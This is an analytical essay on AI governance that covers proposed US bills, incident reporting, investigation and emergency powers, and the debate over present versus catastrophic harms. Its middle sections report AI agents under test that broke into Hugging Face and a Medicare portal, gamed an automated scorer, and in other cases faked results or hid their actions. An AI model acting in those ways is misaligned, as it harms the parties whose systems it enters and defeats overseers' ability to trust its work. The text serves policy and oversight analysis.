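- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, which existing models arguably have, so its reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a system had to meet.
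- Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have done, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Republican and a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. This would give victims a right that New York's law expressly declines to create.

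Wiener has also won a seat in the House and wants federal fines for developers that violate independently verified safety standards. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which will help draft bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

None of the three speakers on the 1 December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a bill to be signed by then, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and any of them could copy the California, New York and Illinois laws while Congress debates whether to allow such state laws.

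## How institutions responded to the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents being tested by several American developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents caused no known injuries, but companies and governments had to decide what to report and to whom, and what to shut down. The reporting laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect, and the companies made most of these decisions themselves.

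### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that 700 agents joined the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August.

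| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected software offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
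| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its role in public |

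Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had received warnings before the attack, but they did not reach the right people. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know what another team had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

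In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August report, the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that the agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack on its systems first and helped to identify who was responsible.

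### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment (METR, 2026). OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

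This access changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents had quickly learned to produce the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. A developer that relied on OpenAI's explanation might only have hidden the answers better.

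OpenAI could remove material from the published version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but the report says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes a cut. The investigation's narrow scope was a bigger limitation. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's network, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

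The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's. They did not set out to explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why the warning from May got lost, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those failures. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

In July, METR had proposed a more thorough process in which developers would log such incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

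### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found from the same family. A developer evidently needs an up-to-date list of its running models to halt one reliably.

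The company also delayed training runs for its most advanced models and the release of its next model, Astra. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

These pauses were probably expensive for OpenAI, and they show that a leading developer will slow down for a few weeks after a serious failure. But OpenAI set the conditions for both stopping and restarting. When it had resumed testing earlier, on 7 July, it had repaired the weakness it knew about, but no outsider had to agree that the repairs were sufficient. Agents found another weakness the next day.

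### Three months to tell Australia

The second case began before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light much later. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

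Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after it began reviewing old test and training runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

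OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell its own leaders, bringing the total to 92. The government was at fault for that last delay. Of the three periods, a law on company reporting could most easily shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had detected its intruders, but governments cannot rely on every victim to do so.

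The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### How the other incidents became public

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that it covered three organisations and badly configured tests dating back to April. In both the Anthropic and Medicare cases, a breach that happened before the Hugging Face attack became public only after it.

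Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, the agents faked results or hid what they had done.

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to its safety, because a company that never searched for incidents would have fewer to disclose. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but it was also spending more than $500,000 a day searching for such incidents. The detailed public accounts cover only a handful of cases, mostly chosen and described by the companies responsible, and none was close to catastrophic. These accounts are good evidence of how reporting can fail, but weak evidence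 of how often agents misbehave or how a government would cope with thousands of casualties.

### What a reporting system needs

Reporting rules have to define what counts as an incident. Under California's and New York's laws, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would not qualify on that ground. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developers. A better definition would cover any case in which an agent enters somebody else's system without permission, even if it does no damage.

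Australia may go further. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government review that recommended considering compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour could include every attempt by a model to cheat on a test. If developers reported each attempt separately, a regulator would struggle to find the serious cases, so they could report only the number of minor ones.

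Reporting deadlines are only a partial remedy. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. Both periods start only when the developer has some sign of a breach, so neither limit would have made much difference during the first 54 days. A law that penalises late reports but not poor monitoring also gives developers a reason not to look for breaches.

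American aviation law addresses Kwon's concern about incomplete facts by requiring two reports. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and then has ten days to file a written report. AI developers could likewise send a short warning at once and correct it later.

The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Under US state laws, reports go to state officials, who are not required to pass them on to a victim in Canberra. The incident channel between the US and China serves only those two governments. Each country could name one office, staffed day and night, to receive such warnings, and developers should also have to tell the victim.

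### Confidential reports and independent investigators

The aviation industry learned from a crash in December 1974 why near misses should be reported. An airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, but their employer had warned only its own pilots.

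The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme soon afterwards. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the scheme since 1976 and removes the names from reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

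An AI safety institute without enforcement powers could fill NASA's role. Engineers would need protection as well as companies, since they may notice failures that managers would prefer to ignore. At present, a company that discloses an incident can expect legal trouble. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Such inquiries may be justified, but without some protection for prompt reporting, they discourage other developers from disclosing incidents.

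Australia expects to shield companies that report incidents in time from some penalties, and it is considering a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The protection will need clear limits. If it covered reckless tests, a developer could avoid those penalties just by reporting what it had done. If it were too narrow, lawyers would advise companies against reporting doubtful cases.

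For serious accidents, the NTSB has powers that METR and Redwood lacked. It decides what to investigate and can demand records and testimony. It is independent of the FAA, so it can examine the regulator's mistakes. Manufacturers contribute experts but do not control the findings. The board looks for causes and does not assign legal blame, and its conclusions about cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

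Neither of the 2026 cases produced a public account comparable to an NTSB report. OpenAI limited the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, and the Australian government published its review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. An AI accident board could do better than the NTSB in one respect, because its investigators could rerun a model under the same conditions, provided the developer preserved it. But a developer, unlike an airline after a crash, can easily overlook or conceal a break-in by its agents, so the board would need inspectors or embedded evaluators to find unreported incidents.

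### Emergency powers

A government may need to stop a dangerous system before an investigation is complete. The FAA, for example, can ground aircraft or suspend an airline's certificate with immediate effect. As a check on misuse, the law lets the airline appeal a suspension to the NTSB, which has 60 days to decide.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI. An official who wanted to halt a model would have to persuade the company or use a law written for another purpose, such as export controls. Those laws do not specify how much evidence of danger an official needs to stop an AI system or when the order should end, and a court might later rule that the law did not authorize the order.

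The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so a power to withdraw products from the market would not have applied to it. The proposed FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by covering development and internal use. But the attack ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. An emergency power would have been useless that week, and would have helped in June or early July only if the earlier warnings had reached the government.

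### Do rules come only after a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argued that governments may be unable to agree quickly on global rules for AI until a crisis makes the harm of doing nothing obvious. The incidents of the following months offer a small test of this claim.

Just two months after OpenAI's email, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new regulator with powers to evaluate models and impose significant penalties, even though he described the hack as minor. But the government agreed only to consider compulsory reporting, and dedicated AI safety legislation is not due until 2027.

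The response elsewhere was weaker. The White House accord that followed in September is voluntary, and the autumn's international declarations are not binding. Several bills in Washington would make incident reporting mandatory, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what could become law.

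Chatham House's claim about global rules has held up so far. It would be wrong if applied to all AI rules, since the European Union and California passed their laws before any of these incidents. The claim is also hard to disprove, because if binding global rules never come, its supporters can reply that the crisis was not bad enough.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one. In his November lectures, Christiano argued that the attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. If he is right, governments cannot safely wait for a larger crisis, because they might not be able to recover from it.

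The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station suggests a more useful version of the argument. The Soviet Union said nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The accident created the political will, but governments could agree so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to receive the reports and had published voluntary guidelines the year before that officials could work from.

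## Arguments for putting present harms first, and the replies

Licences, audits, insurance and limits on development are all expensive or restrict freedom, and their supporters usually justify them by the risk of catastrophe. Critics have argued for years that governments should put present harms first. Their several arguments are separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Certain harms and speculative ones

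In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They had written the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. They said the letter ignored harm already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was polluting the information people rely on, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They also named groups affected, including migrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, and artists whose work companies had used without permission.

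The four researchers also worried that talking about AI as a mind that might turn on humanity shifts blame from the company that built it to the machine. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, likewise urged people to concentrate on "problems of today". This position has a practical advantage because existing victims can testify and a regulator can find out whether a remedy helped them.

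The journal *Nature* took the same side that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), who have both led research on existential risk at Cambridge, replied in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things at once. Their main argument was that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse than an unnecessary test.

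Price and Connelly's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggested that a technology that might threaten humanity should carry no more risk than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which they put at about one in ten million.

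The comparison has limits, which Price and Connelly partly acknowledged. The Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence or seen one fail. Still, it is hard to dispute Price and Connelly's claim that *Nature* lacked the expertise to rule out a threat to humanity from AI, and they didn't claim to know that the threat was real.

Justice is a better reason than certainty to put present harms first. Certainty is not sufficient, since governments rightly build flood defences for people nobody can yet name. But if a company is wronging someone now, it owes that person a remedy, even if a larger disaster is possible. Price and Connelly compare the sizes of harms, which does not address this obligation. Their argument supports adding catastrophic risk to a regulator's work, but does not show that the regulator may neglect existing victims to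 make room for it. Researchers have begun to test how often such neglect occurs.

### Probabilities without a basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they described three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and nothing else resembles one closely enough to stand in for it.
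- **A reliable model.** Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
- **Personal judgement.** This is all that remains for AI, and people's judgements differ enormously.

The table gives estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

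| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's good track record on other questions would not show whether to believe their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts.

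Their conclusion is political as well as statistical. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". On this view, a guess does not justify a ban on publishing model weights, which would take something valuable from researchers and businesses.

One reply is that even low estimates justify a great deal of precaution. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 30 million lives, and a 3% chance means 240 million. But at one in a million the expected loss is 8,000, far fewer than die on the roads each year. The argument depends on the probability, so it gives no reason for precaution to someone who thinks the probability has no basis.

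A better reply does not depend on a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a belief of only 1/6 that the next roll will show a star, because you know of one star. But the plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you know of only two blank sides. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, which would hide how much you don't know.

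Lohn applies the same idea to AI. Two experts might both put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. The first has evidence on every part of the question, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against. The second is 99.6% ignorant, and the little evidence available to that expert divides in the same proportion. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A government advised by the second would have good reason to fund research and prepare safeguards for later use, but a weaker case for an immediate ban.

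Uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if the risk was so hard to estimate. He added that governments should also look for policies that help if the risk turns out to be high.

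The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But a developer that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk, without consent, on millions of people who could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Better forecasts will not settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is a serious objection to a halt lasting decades, but hardly an objection to a law that makes companies publish their test results.

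### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

*Nature* also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies. Governments that expect such a machine compete to develop and control it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. Other critics fear instead that strict rules would help these companies through regulatory capture.

Companies' conduct also casts doubt on their sincerity. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that if the industry leaders who signed the Statement on AI Risk really thought their next models might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September 2026, Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) described the calls for restraint as little more than "performative virtue signalling"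 and noted that both men's companies were preparing to sell shares, with Anthropic seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Investors may take warnings that a product is dangerously powerful as evidence of its capabilities.

The lobbying record does not fit a simple version of this argument. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said in early 2026 that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". According to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, he thinks these critics want regulations that would slow the industry. No company has gained more from the AI boom than Nvidia, and a cap on training would directly reduce its sales. Huang would have little reason to complain about fear of catastrophe if it were mainly good marketing.

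Motives are also poor evidence about danger. Price and Connelly warn that people with something to lose often attack the character of those who raise the alarm, so decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the executives may be acting out of self-interest but say that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

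The objection is more convincing as a warning about the content of the rules. A company can admit that catastrophe is possible while pressing for a remedy that barely burdens it, and the voluntary White House accord is open to that suspicion. Legislators can ask how much a proposal would burden the companies that support it. An audit by someone the company did not choose would place a real burden on a large developer, while an expensive licence may burden its competitors more than the developer itself.

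### Whose values the agenda reflects

Another objection is that a small and unusual group decided that extinction should come first. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a family of movements that they connect with twentieth-century eugenics. These include transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, and longtermism, the view that people who may live in the far future have great moral weight. They argued that the same ideas motivate both the people racing to build such systems and many of those warning about them. They proposed building tools for defined tasks instead, which engineers can test properly.

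Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) raises the moral worry that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice people alive today to prevent a predicted extinction. DAIR's statement made a related demand, that the people AI affects most should have a say in decisions about it.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk from within the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected that the field's dominant approach defined catastrophe in terms of transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that few people accept. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic ways of judging risks. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count.

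However, people can care about catastrophe without accepting longtermism, as Jones's spending estimates showed. Polls also show that the fear extends well beyond any one movement, and an idea with unattractive origins can still be true.

These replies mostly don't answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about procedure. The specialists in the Delphi study came mostly from Europe and North America, and more American adults see a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction. If a wider public set the agenda, catastrophe would probably be on it but not at the top. The remedies also affect people who had no part in choosing them, such as the former AI researchers who would be monitored under the draft treaty. Even someone who thinks the risk is high has reason to want public consent for such measures, because a policy that most people regard as the project of a small group is unlikely to last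 for decades.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the phrase allows for very large effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may escape human control. In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that worries about existential threats were valid and he was glad people were studying them, but he expected AI's effects to arrive over decades.

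"AI as Normal Technology" begins its case against treating AI as an exceptional danger with how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Markets and regulators can also punish carelessness. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

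Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make models refuse all harmful requests. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff give better protection, and they also work against malicious emails written without AI.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They use the word to mean that it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation could show that the risk is zero.

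In place of restriction they recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They divide the measures into four groups:

| Measures | Examples | Would they help against superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical staff in government | Yes |
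| Preparing for specific harms | Early warning, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Yes |
| Spreading power and access | Open models, several competing regulators | They might make it harder to control |

The last row shows where the two camps conflict. Controlling a superintelligence might require concentrating the technology in a few closely watched places, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard concentrated power as a danger in itself. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all.

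In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but thought AI too dangerous to treat as normal. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time unless governments keep tightening them.

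Their position has some historical support. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can have also been free for years, and they have mostly helped defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, since teenagers could at first bring down major websites. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

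Critics have raised several objections to the argument. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is abnormal, which makes strong defences more urgent. Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

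The greatest difficulty for resilience is irreversible harm. People improved computer security by repairing the damage after attacks, which works only if they survive each attack and can still learn from it. Lessons from a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor would address this danger with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter control of hazardous materials. These measures are good whatever one thinks of AI, since they would also stop attackers who don't use it. But if one supplier ignores the screening, or a model finds a way around it, there may be no second line of defence.

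Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium is also too strong, because advanced chips are such a bottleneck for now. The value of a restriction depends on how long it can hold and whether defenders would use the time. Restriction and defence can therefore complement each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare.

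### What the events of 2026 changed

A 2023 DAIR statement called powerful digital minds "imaginary". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to be conscious or superintelligent, and the incident made it much harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

The attack also exposed a gap in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expected dangerous systems to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted them with important work. But no business had deployed these agents, and the attack happened during a test, which was supposed to be the safe stage. They also expected bad behaviour to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, but OpenAI kept testing despite early warnings.

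Narayanan and Kapoor's main 2026 essay on these risks appeared two months before the attack, but its reasoning suggests an answer. The agents had no plan to seize power, and Hugging Face contained the damage with ordinary security work. According to Hendrix, in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, the company also appears to have used an open Chinese model to help fend them off. If so, a rule against open models would have removed one of its defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, also drew a practical lesson, that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents.

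The critics can also point to the limits of current systems. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, which they list in *At a glance*, with early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. If that remains true, AI systems will not soon improve themselves without human help. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, with their claimed solutions to 377 open questions, with the author's bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

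The bank's chatbot is good evidence that AI will change the economy slowly, but it is little evidence about catastrophe, because an agent that breaks into a computer system does not have to wait for a bank to reorganise its work. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote in May that human attackers skip the slow process of adoption. The events of 2026 therefore support their economic forecast better than their view of safety. Agents have now been observed acting against their developer's intentions on a large scale. The risk that this will lead to mass death remains speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, since nobody has shown whether it is zero or greater than zero.

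### Positions that reject the choice

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society, until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, reducing disinformation may also help prevent extinction.

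Her theory helps explain why present harms could matter even to someone who cares only about survival. It is hard to test, though, because societies have survived a great deal of misinformation and inequality, and no one knows how much more they could withstand. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about slow damage but consider it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also worry less than she does about deliberate attackers and more about the ordinary pursuit of profit.

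Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) for separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk, meaning the contest over whose concerns get attention and money. Someone can then agree that engineered pathogens are dangerous and still object to how much influence AI companies have over the response. They warned that if the two camps keep fighting, society may manage neither set of risks.

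People had tried to bridge the divide well before ChatGPT. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has aimed to cover both short-term and long-term questions since 2016. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked there, published a paper on connecting the two. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, including how certain a harm is and how extreme it would be. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, would be both near and extreme.

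In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made perhaps the most useful suggestion. They borrowed from legal theory the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher can both demand access to a company's test results without agreeing about superintelligence.

Others have argued that work on present harms directly reduces later ones. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An essay in the magazine Noema points out that a flawed and fairly stupid system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions. The argument holds for dangers that come from unreliable software or unaccountable companies. It is weaker for biological weapons, because making a hiring tool fair to every applicant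 does not help anyone find out whether a different model can design a virus.

### Which instruments serve both aims

Audits can address both present harms and catastrophic risk if the law is broad enough. Every auditor needs access to the system, independence from the company and penalties for those who mislead them. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing among the measures that both camps support. But an auditor looking for discrimination studies how a hiring tool treats real applicants, while one looking for catastrophic capabilities may need a biologist's help to test an unreleased model. Illinois's compulsory audits concern catastrophic risk, so job applicants who suffer discrimination will gain little from them. A legislature could write one set of rules on access and independence for both kinds of specialist.

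Incident reporting is probably the easiest instrument to share. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, while California's covers only events connected with catastrophic risk. A broad definition does not guarantee that companies will report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported in Europe unless officials interpret the Act in light of its purpose. An office that accepted every kind of report would also need staff to sort them, or it could miss one warning about an escaped agent among ten thousand complaints about deepfakes.

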